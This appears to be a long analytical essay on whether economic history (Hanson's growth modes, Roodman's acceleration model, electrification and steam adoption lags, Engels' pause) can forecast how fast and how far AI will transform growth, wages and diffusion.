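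There are very few population estimates for the hunting era. Hanson used one of about 10,000 people two million years ago and another of about half a million people, which he dated to 750,000 BC. That fiftyfold increase is about 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or one every 220,000 years or so. Hanson's fitted doubling time for hunting is close to this, at 224,000 years.

Hanson assumed that each mode grows at its own steady rate, and looked for the rates and dates that best fit the 54 data points. His preferred version also estimates how abruptly each mode gave way to the next. Farming displaced hunting fairly sharply, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. Industry took over much more gradually, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

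| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times faster |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 145 times faster |

To estimate the speed of the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that the next jump would be about as large as one of the earlier ones. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, and dividing that by the three past ratios between successive doubling times gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson called the estimate "remarkably precise" because these figures agree so closely. But one of the ratios compares human hunters with the growth of animal brains since the Cambrian, which Hanson admitted was not obviously economic growth, so only two of the ratios clearly compare economies.

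To estimate when the next growth mode would begin, Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings of output. Hunting had lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6. Industry had already passed 9, so the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Basing the estimate on the brain era instead gave 2072, and a different way of counting doublings gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson concluded that a new mode was likely within a century.

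The forecast speed also depends on the type of curve fitted. When Hanson added the modes together, the best fit needed an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years that was hard to interpret. The next doubling time could then be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson (1998) had first announced a similar forecast to an online mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, of a new mode within about fifty years with a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of a later version gives a doubling time measured in days, though Hanson wrote there that the record only "weakly suggests" such a change.

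Hanson tested the method by fitting the curves to data up to 1900. The simpler curve forecast that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and the preferred curve forecast 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

The preferred curve closely fits two million years of estimates, but it was badly wrong about the twenty years after 2000. It has industry overtaking farming in 2020, when the world economy should be growing at the average of the two rates, about 5.5 per cent a year, and doubling every 12 or 13 years. Basil Halperin (2026), in *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, puts the modern doubling time at about 35 years.

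### Putting a number on "transformative"

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky used the same eras to define transformative AI, as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk and is now called Coefficient Giving. His definition let people discuss very large effects without first agreeing on whether a machine had human-level intelligence.

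Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected this definition and three others, and found all four ambiguous. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, had written of "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which leaves open what counts as radical. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone instead proposed three grades, all of which require a practically irreversible change, meaning one that no motivated group could undo even with the necessary knowledge and resources.

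*Narrowly transformative AI* would change one area of life in this way, as nuclear weapons changed war. *Transformative AI*, in their usage, would change most important areas of life, as electricity did. *Radically transformative AI* would also change the basic measures of human progress, as farming and the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky uses "transformative" for what they call "radically transformative", so readers have to check which meaning a writer intends.

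Even the top grade is not defined by a number. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone illustrate it with a graph of world output since 2000 BC, which bends sharply upward around the Industrial Revolution. They also note that past changes of this size seem to have come from clusters of technologies rather than a single one. AI may itself be a cluster, though, since it includes language processing, computer vision and robot learning.

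Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined whether AI could push the growth of world output above 30 per cent a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as having "transformative effects" in a scenario where American growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030.

Britain's economy never grew at anything close to 30 per cent a year during the Industrial Revolution. At 1 per cent a year, income per person takes about 70 years to double, while an economy growing at 30 per cent doubles in less than three. Growth of 30 per cent is "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution only in how many times faster it is than the growth that came before.

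### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

Some forecasters think that growth sped up continuously, without separate eras. David Roodman, in a 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy, fitted a single curve to the long record. The basic equation is:

g = s × yᴮ

Here *g* is the growth rate, *y* is the size of the world economy, and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is 0, the economy always grows at the same rate. If *B* is more than 0, a bigger economy grows faster. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC, so each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent, and each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before.

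If one doubling of the economy takes 100 years, the following ones take about 68, 47 and 32 years, and so on. The infinitely many doublings take only about 315 years in total, so on this curve the economy would become infinitely large on a definite date, which mathematicians call a *singularity*.

Nobody expects the economy to become infinite. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date passed last month, and population growth had slowed long before it as families had fewer children. Hanson also fitted such a curve to world output. It reached infinity in 2004 and fitted much worse than the growth modes, with an average error of 10 per cent compared with less than 2 per cent.

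Roodman improved the model by including random shocks, so that a plague or a burst of invention affects all later growth. The model then gives a range of futures instead of one date, and Roodman could also test its curve against history. When he fitted it to the years up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. That is mild evidence that the Industrial Revolution was a separate jump.

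Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made the fuller case against the smooth curve in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020). He thinks the ancient data are too poor to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps. Radiocarbon evidence suggests that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions, as industry later did. He also thinks the smooth model overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. If he is right, the long record gives less reason to expect explosive growth than it seems to.

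If long-run growth followed a smooth curve, it sped up as the economy got bigger, and the steady growth of the past century is an interruption that might end. If growth instead rose in separate jumps, each jump had its own cause, and predicting another would require knowing what could cause it.

Roodman replied in the discussion under Garfinkel's post. Garfinkel had mostly attacked the claim that the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, which means a *B* of 1. But the economy heads for a singularity if *B* is above 0. Roodman accepted that growth may come in jumps, and even that all the jumps may be behind us. But he said jumps don't rule out explosive growth, since each of Hanson's growth modes is faster than the last. If the economy doubled in weeks under the next mode, the mode after that might arrive within days and double the economy in seconds.

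In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued that a model with three separate growth modes has more adjustable numbers than a single curve, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel doubted that history was as tidy as either model. His favourite alternative was that growth before modern times was mostly a mess, with a rough upper limit on its rate.

Karnofsky discussed the same choice in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, and thought that explosive growth this century was possible either way. That is right, but "possible" covers a wide range of probabilities. If there were two jumps in the past 10,000 years and one counts by the calendar, the chance of another in any given century is about 2 per cent. If one counts by doublings of output, as Hanson did, the next jump is already overdue. Two jumps are too few to show which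 way of counting is right.

### How large was the break?

In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, the economist Matt Clancy (2026) accepts that growth accelerated during the Industrial Revolution and asks how surprising that was. He begins with an argument that supporters of explosive growth often make. British output per person grew by about 0.07 per cent a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02 per cent a year from 1850 to 1913, which is about fifteen times faster. According to this argument, people in the 1700s would have been wrong to find that acceleration incredible, so people today should not dismiss a tenfold one.

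Clancy replies that a tenfold increase in growth was less unusual then than it would be now. Ten times 0.07 per cent is only 0.7 per cent, and in a farming country one good harvest could raise output per person by more than that. Years of such growth were relatively common when the Industrial Revolution began, but years in which growth is ten times its long-run average are much rarer today.

He then compares the break with the standard deviation of growth, which measures how much growth ordinarily varies from year to year. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation was 3 percentage points before the Industrial Revolution and is 2.5 points now. The rise from 0.07 to 1.02 per cent is 0.95 points, or about a third of the old standard deviation. A third of today's standard deviation is about 0.8 points, and adding that to growth of 2 per cent gives about 2.8 per cent. Clancy reaches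 the same figure for the richest economies. That would be a large improvement but far below explosive growth.

The argument about incredulity has a good reply. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 3 points, it would take about forty years of data to be fairly confident that average growth had risen by 0.95 points. People living through the early Industrial Revolution would therefore have seen nothing as startling as explosive growth. The change was that good years kept coming for generations.

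Clancy's method is a weaker guide to how large the next break could be. Year-to-year variation in growth mostly reflected harvests, disease and errors in the data, none of which limits how fast an economy can grow in the long run. If medieval England had had steadier weather, the same rise in growth would have been a larger multiple of the standard deviation, and the method would produce a higher figure for today.

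A worse problem is that the multiple depends on a starting rate close to zero. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, reports growth per person of 0.13 per cent a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48 per cent from 1700 to 1870, less than a fourfold rise. Gordon's figure for the four centuries up to 1700 is 0.2 per cent. Nobody alive at the time could have noticed the difference between 0.07 and 0.2 per cent, but it determines whether growth of 1.02 per cent is fifteen times the old rate or five times.

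The same event can therefore support very different forecasts. Halperin puts growth per person in the United States at about 2 per cent a year, and the table applies the British break to that rate.

| Way of measuring the British break | Size of the break | Same break from 2 per cent today |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple, with Clancy's dates | About 15 times | About 29 per cent a year |
| Multiple, with Broadberry's dates | About 3.7 times | About 7 per cent a year |
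| Percentage points, with Clancy's dates | 0.95 points | About 3 per cent a year |
| Clancy's comparison with yearly variation | Part of a standard deviation | About 2.8 per cent a year |

In *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, Will Rinehart (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, compares annual growth rates instead of multiples. He notes that Britain's total output grew by 2.3 per cent a year in its strongest period, when Dickens and Marx were writing in London. American output grew by 2.2 per cent a year from 2000 to 2025. The British figure agrees with the lower growth estimates that Crafts and others established. A country can therefore grow about as fast as Britain did during the Industrial Revolution without anyone calling it a revolution. The Industrial Revolution stands out because centuries of near-stagnation came before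 it and a long period of growth followed.

A forecaster who looks only at recent history makes the opposite mistake from one who counts in multiples, and would dismiss growth of 20 or 30 per cent as impossible. Halperin shows that American output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, apart from a dip in the Great Depression. Running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web did not change the trend. But this record starts after the last great acceleration, so it contains no example of one. Someone who used the same method in Britain in 1652 would have had four hundred years of evidence against sustained growth of 1 per cent.

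A future break in growth looks ordinary when growth is measured in multiples of a tiny earlier rate, and impossible when only recent decades are counted. Neither method shows what AI can do. Halperin presents both the last 150 years of steady growth and a million years in which the world economy's doubling time fell from about 100,000 years to 35, and leaves readers to decide which record to start from.

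Those two records also measure different things. The steady 2 per cent is growth in output per person, while the long acceleration is in total output, which for most of history grew mainly because the population did. Clancy's figures are per person, and Garfinkel and Davidson are concerned with total output. The long record therefore mostly shows what happens when the number of workers rises, and it is relevant to AI mainly if AI can add to that number.

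### Machines that replace workers

Supporters of explosive growth can answer Clancy that most past technologies helped people work but still needed people to use them. AI that could do nearly every job would remove that limit, and the normal variation in British growth before 1750 would tell us little about what follows.

Davidson gives two mechanisms by which AI could cause explosive growth. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, but AI systems that produce ideas could restart it. The second mechanism is investment. If machines account for 0.3 of production, in the sense used in growth accounting, doubling them without hiring anyone raises output by only 23 per cent. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling them doubles output, and the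 extra output pays for more machines.

Davidson's remaining argument is that growth has sped up greatly over history and nobody is sure why, so even someone who distrusts all the models should give explosive growth some probability. This argument needs no mechanism, but it depends on the long-run record, so the uncertainty over which clock to use applies to it too.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the investment loop sustains steady growth only if output rises exactly in proportion to machines. If output rises slightly less than that, each new machine adds a little less than the last, and growth eventually slows. If it rises slightly more, output accelerates toward infinity.

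The objection is correct about the distant future but matters less for the next few decades. Suppose that people keep investing the same share of output and that machines do not wear out. If doubling the machines raises output by 87 per cent, the growth rate halves only after the stock of machines has grown a thousandfold. If doubling them raises output by only 41 per cent, the growth rate halves once the stock has quadrupled. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the economy would still need things that investors cannot multiply, such as land or human labour.

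*Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that British growth took off because new technology let producers do without much of the land they had needed. Land had traditionally limited production, and AI might remove the limit set by labour in the same way. The essay concedes that current data are little help in judging how close this is. The largest unknown is how much human labour is still needed to produce AI.

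In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones give a reason to doubt that AI will cause explosive growth. They model AI as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation, from the spinning jenny through the steam engine and electricity to computer chips. On this view, machines have been replacing labour throughout the period in which American growth per person stayed near 2 per cent. Explosive growth would require AI to automate tasks much faster than earlier machines did, or to automate the last tasks that limit how much the others can produce.

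Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, expects gradual and staggered effects if AI is a general purpose technology like electricity. If AI eventually replaces human labour in most areas, he thinks the closest comparisons are the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. This seems the most sensible use of the long-run record, because it bases the expected size of the effect on how much human labour AI can replace rather than on an assumption that another revolution is due.

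Recent forecasts differ mainly on how soon machines could replace that much labour. Korinek and colleagues get their 15 per cent by assuming that AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collected predictions from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested 30 per cent or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas told people to prepare for doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

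The economist Ben Moll and Alex Imas believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. But they expect economic growth of only about 4 to 5 per cent a year over the next ten to fifteen years, because they think AI will affect the economy with "long and variable lags".

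## Records of slow adoption and forecasts of gradual change

Economists who expect long lags from AI usually have the electrification of American factories in mind. Paul David made this example famous in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, where the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, stands for electric power as a whole.

### One engine, one motor

Thomas Edison's companies opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882, mainly to sell electric light. Most factories then ran on a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shaft to each machine below. The shaft had to turn even when only one machine was working. Owners often built factories with several storeys to keep the machines close to the engine.

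The first factory owners to use electricity for power often replaced the steam engine with one large motor. This saved some fuel but left the shafts and belts in place. "Group drive" came next, with several motors each turning a shorter shaft for a group of related machines. David and Wright found that owners often simply added these motors to their existing equipment. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. With the shafts gone, owners could build and arrange their factories more efficiently, and could change one department without stopping the rest.

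American factories switched to unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor, mainly in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power stations opened. Their productivity surged in the same decade.

Part of the delay came from the price of electricity, which did not fall much until about 1914 to 1917, when power companies built large stations and joined them into regional networks. But David and Wright attribute most of it to old factories that still worked. Suppose a new electric factory costs 100 and saves its owner 8 a year. An owner whose steam-driven factory is in good order needs more than twelve years to earn back the money. An owner whose factory has worn out must spend 80 on a new one anyway, so the electric design costs only 20 extra and pays for itself in two and a half years. Both owners know about the motors and are behaving sensibly, so the technology spreads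 about as fast as old factories wear out, however good the motors are.

David argued that computers were at a similar stage. By David and Wright's figures, American business was about as computerized in the late 1980s as American factories were electrified around 1900, so it was too early to be disappointed. Productivity growth then picked up in the mid-1990s, as the growth accounts for computing show. This made the dynamo story look like a successful prediction, and it became the standard reason to expect slow effects from later technologies.

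David and Wright were more careful than many who cite them. They wrote in 1999 that comparing computers with electric motors did not prove that computers would eventually cause a boom, much less that they would spread along the same curve, because the outcome depended on decisions that companies and governments had yet to make.

The lag also differed between countries. Britain caught up in the 1930s, although it had set up a Central Electricity Board only in 1926 and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. British owners could copy a factory layout that Americans had spent decades working out. The forty-year lag was therefore the pioneer's. A hospital that adopts AI after others have learned how to organise work around it may need much less time.

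### Steam engines and the dating of eras

Steam took even longer to spread. The historian John Kanefsky estimated that in 1760, almost half a century after Newcomen's engine, steam supplied only about 6 per cent of the power in British mining and manufacturing, and water 82 per cent. Steam's share rose to 21 per cent in 1800, equalled water's in 1830, and reached 90 per cent in 1870. Nearly half of the roughly 2,200 steam engines that historians have traced up to 1800 were at mines, where coal was often cheap and flooding was a constant problem.

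The delay was partly due to disbelief. Cornish mines had to bring in coal by sea from Wales, so their owners cared more than most about saving fuel. From 1811 they paid for a monthly report on how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. Cornish engineers improved their high-pressure engines quickly, and by the 1830s they were reporting more than twice the performance of James Watt's best engines. Lancashire mills kept their low-pressure engines, partly because coal was cheaper there and the high-pressure design suited pumps better than mill machinery. But some Lancashire engineers also thought the Cornish figures were grossly exaggerated.

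Coal cost more in London than in Cornwall, so London's waterworks had good reason to switch to the Cornish engine for pumping. They nevertheless waited until 1838, and even then the managers insisted on a penalty if the engine fell short of its promised performance over twelve months.

In *General purpose technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compared electricity and computers in the United States, dating the electrical era from 1894 to 1930 and the computer era from 1971 onwards. Productivity growth slowed at the start of both eras, and slowed more at the start of the computer era. Computers fell in price much faster than electricity had and led to more patents. But electricity spread faster than computers and more evenly across industries, which counts against the view that each technology spreads faster than the one before.

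### AI as normal technology

In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (the initials stand for "modern advanced machine-learning models"), the economist Brad DeLong applies the dynamo story to AI almost unchanged. He counts nearly half a century between the dynamo and the reorganised factory, and expects AI to follow the same path. He also argues that if AI lets everyone write three times as fast, everyone will have three times as much to read. Someone who now splits the day evenly between writing and reading would need a sixth of a day to write and a day and a half to read. Only people who spend more than three-quarters of their time writing would gain.

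DeLong accepts the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add perhaps 1 per cent to American output over a decade. That estimate is for the AI of 2025, which could profitably automate about 5 per cent of tasks. The dynamo story does not support such a small number, because electricity's effect was delayed but eventually large.

Kishtainy expects AI to bring benefits sooner than earlier technologies did, but still thinks it will need new ways of working. Steam meant moving workers into factories, electricity meant rebuilding production lines, and computers meant changing how companies ran their offices. Kishtainy also thinks AI may well bring a fourth industrial revolution.

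The fullest version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. The essay describes AI today, predicts its near future and advises on how to treat it. They contrast their view with the idea that AI will soon be a superintelligence, something like a separate species.

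Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into three stages. *Invention* produces a new method, such as a large language model. *Innovation* turns the method into a product or application, such as a code editor with AI built in. *Diffusion* is the spread of the product through the economy. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, split diffusion into two parts, in which individuals first adopt the product and learn to use it, and then organisations, laws and habits adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limits. In the history of electricity, the dynamo belongs to invention, the industrial motor to innovation, and the redesigned factory to diffusion.

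In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so how well new models perform is not evidence for or against their view. Many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. American air traffic control still uses equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are obvious. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to produce more work, the client may be no better off.

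Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend a policy of *resilience*. If benefits and harms arise when people use AI, governments can intervene at many points after a model exists. They want policymakers to prepare to respond quickly to effects that nobody can foresee, instead of relying on forecasts or trying to prevent all harm. A government that followed this advice might, for example, strengthen hospitals' computer systems against attack and put less effort into keeping a capable model out of people's hands. According to the summary in oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the policy also treats reducing uncertainty as a major goal and holds that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that this is not an argument against laws on present harms such as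 deepfakes.

The history supports the economic part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument much better than the safety part. Sunk costs, regulation and the difficulty of reorganising work slowed the adoption of electricity. They will probably slow a hospital's adoption of AI too, but a criminal gang has no sunk costs and no regulator to satisfy, so it may adopt a new capability soon after someone invents it. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that the two parts are separate, and say a reader can accept either without the other. On safety, they argue that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals.

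Oliviahelens thinks *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about the job market of 2035, but rejects its comparison of AI to past technologies. In the version of the essay posted on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, Oliviahelens calls it a non sequitur to go from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is like past technologies". The logical point is fair, because impacts would start gradually both with a technology like electricity and with something much larger.

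### Which stage the new evidence is about

Surveys of generative AI use appear to contradict slow diffusion. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reported that 45 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it by late 2024, and that 27 per cent of workers had used it for work in the previous week. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) put overall use at 54.6 per cent a year later. An earlier round of the survey had found 39.4 per cent about two years after ChatGPT appeared. Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) reported that the internet took two years to reach 20 per cent and the personal computer took three.

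These comparisons measure adoption from each technology's first mass-market product. A personal computer was expensive in 1981, whereas ChatGPT was free to anyone with a phone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this removed one obstacle, but insist that "deployment is not diffusion". They care about how long people use AI and for what. In 2025, almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users were using those models on a given day.

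AI has spread faster than earlier technologies overall, but not at work, where productivity gains would have to come from. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* finds that workers are adopting AI about as fast as they adopted personal computers in the 1980s, and personal computers took about fifteen years to have a visible effect on productivity.

AI use at work is also shallow. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But in only 40 per cent of occupations, and for fewer than 3 per cent of job tasks, do at least half of workers use it. Most workplaces seem to have adopted AI, but few seem to have reorganised work around it, much as many factories first installed electric motors without rearranging their machines.

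Company surveys are harder to compare over time. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", but since November 2025 has asked about any business function, so some of the rise in reported use after that date may come from the wider question. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that industries with more AI use have had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States. They did not establish that AI was the cause, and productivity in industries such as software may already have been growing faster.

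The results from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, mostly concern invention. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. METR's original results showed the horizon doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent whatever the assumptions. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a ten-hour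 horizon could really be about four hours or twenty-three if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow.

A computer can check the answers to these tasks. Models do less well on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below" it for models from a year earlier.

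A strong test score also does not make a useful application. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two ranked strongest by the research organisation Epoch AI, on some of Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark trends with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmarks implied a horizon 33 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times Google's.

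This is the gap between invention and application that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but its existence does not establish how long it will last. Lancashire's engineers were right that an engine's performance in pumping did not establish how well it would work in a mill, but they were wrong about high-pressure steam.

AI companies are the hardest case for the gradual view because they invent the technology, build the product and use it themselves. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. The update's forecasters all now expect that in 2027 some company will have AI researchers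 so good that it would rather give up its human researchers than its AI ones.

The estimate is uncertain because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it was open to more than one reading. A smaller trial gives the estimate some support. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster, using either an older or a newer model assigned at random. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. But the trial covered only one programming task, which had a clear measure of success.

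If the estimate is roughly right, AI has already gone through all three stages in one industry within a few years. That industry had unusually few obstacles to adoption, because its workers know the technology better than anyone, can check much of their output by running it, and need no regulator's permission to change how they work. The result therefore indicates how quickly AI can spread where obstacles are few, but it is a much weaker guide to adoption in hospitals or railways.

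Faster invention matters for other industries mainly if it can also shorten diffusion. An electric motor could not plan a new factory, but AI can rewrite a company's software, draft its procedures and train its staff, which would speed up much of the work that took American manufacturers decades. It would not make rival agencies agree or get a law through parliament. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on such institutional and political obstacles, and doubt that even AI systems able to improve themselves could overcome them. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such systems arrive.

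### From 2027 to 2102

To predict a date from this history, a forecaster has to choose a start date for AI and decide which past technology's lag to apply. That lag also depends on the start date chosen for the past technology. The table dates the start of steam's largest contribution to British growth to 1850, the American manufacturing surge to 1919, and the computer revival to 1996.

| Technology | Clock starts with | Gains from | Lag in years |
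|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | 1850 | 138 |
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850 | 81 |
| Electricity | Edison's power stations, 1882 | 1919 | 37 |
| Electricity | Jovanovic and Rousseau's date, 1894 | 1919 | 25 |
| Computers | Intel's microprocessor and Jovanovic and Rousseau's date, 1971 | 1996 | 25 |
| Computers | IBM's personal computer, 1981 | 1996 | 15 |

The lags of roughly 15, 40 and 80 years are counted from the personal computer, Edison's power stations and Watt's steam engine patent, respectively. For AI, two obvious starting points are 2012, when a deep neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

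| AI's clock starts in | 15 years | 40 years | 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2027 | 2052 | 2092 |
| 2022 | 2037 | 2062 | 2102 |

The same history can be used to forecast a productivity boom next year or in the next century. The choice of start date shifts the forecast by ten years and the choice of precedent by sixty-five, so the choice of precedent needs more justification than it usually gets.

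The start date still matters, because people often choose it inconsistently. DeLong counts electricity's half-century from the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s. The equivalent for AI would be something like Frank Rosenblatt's neural network of 1957, but no AI boom arrived fifty years later, in 2007. If the count starts with ChatGPT, a popular product, the matching comparison is with another popular product, such as the personal computer, which would put the AI boom in 2037.

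Many people would choose the shortest lag because they think lags are shrinking, but the evidence for that trend is weak. The first table gives 81 years for steam, 37 for electricity and 15 for computers, but it counts electricity from a power station and computers from a product on sale in shops. With Jovanovic and Rousseau's dates, electricity and computers both took 25 years. Only the drop from steam to the later technologies appears with both sets of dates.

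A better reason to expect a shorter lag for AI is that less of what it replaces is physical. A factory building lasts for decades, while a company can replace its software in a few years. But where adopting AI means replacing a hospital's staffing rules or a country's air traffic system, the lag could be as long as electricity's or longer. On this reasoning, the lag will differ by industry, and forecasters would do better to estimate it for each one, starting with what its managers would have to replace.

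## Wage and job records and the case for regulation

If AI's benefits take a long time to arrive, workers will want to know how they will fare in the meantime. People who look to the Industrial Revolution for an answer usually argue about a few decades when British output grew much faster than wages.

### Engels' pause

In *Engels’ pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) compared output per worker with the average wage adjusted for the cost of living (the real wage). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Allen named the earlier period after Engels, who had described it in 1845.

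Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. After 1800, new technology increased the demand for machinery, buildings and cities faster than the country could pay for them. The profit rate rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent in the mid-nineteenth. Owners saved and invested part of their profits, and by about 1850 the stock of capital had caught up with the technology. Wages then rose along with output. When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause almost disappeared, because the country had fewer extra workers to equip.

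The size of the gap depends on the data. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the rise in output per worker with Allen's method and got 39 per cent instead of 46. Estimates of real wages differ much more. The table compares four of them with Crafts's corrected output figure.

| Wage estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Change in wages relative to output per worker |
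|---|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% | −19% |
| Feinstein's money wages with Allen's prices | 18% | −15% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% | −3% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% | +5% |

By Clark's figures, workers did slightly better than the economy as a whole. Allen replies that Clark's price index is better than Feinstein's in some places and worse in others, and that an index built from the best parts of both is close to Feinstein's. Wage growth pauses even with Clark's index. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two more optimistic wage series.

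Crafts then kept Allen's wage figures but replaced his output figures with newer annual estimates. By 1820, output per worker had risen by about 16 per cent since 1770 and real wages by about 12 per cent, so there was hardly a gap. The increases since 1770 were 44 and 27 per cent by 1840, and 54 and 49 per cent by 1850. On these data, the pause fell mostly in the 1820s and 1830s, and before then both wages and output grew slowly.

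A wage can also rise relative to the price of what a worker makes without buying more food. Suppose a weaver earns 10 shillings a week and cloth costs 1 shilling a yard. If the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same, the wage is worth 20 yards of cloth instead of 10. The employer is then paying out a larger share of what the weaver makes, but the wage buys no more bread. Something like this happened in Britain, where cotton goods became much cheaper and food did not.

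Allen measured labour's share of national income using the cost of living, and found that it fell from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 44 per cent in 1860. Crafts used the prices of what the economy produced, which is the right measure for this purpose, and found that the share rose to about 60 per cent. Profits grew as a share of income between 1770 and 1860, but mainly at the expense of landowners' rents. Crafts's result is a strong objection to the claim that factory owners took the workers' share. But living standards improved little, since workers in 1840 could buy only 27 per cent more than in 1770.

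Some historians blame slow wage growth on events that had little to do with machines. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. Allen left these events out of his model because it reproduced the pause in wage growth without them. But he had calibrated the model to British data, so its good fit shows only that the pause can be explained without war and bad harvests, which could still have made it worse.

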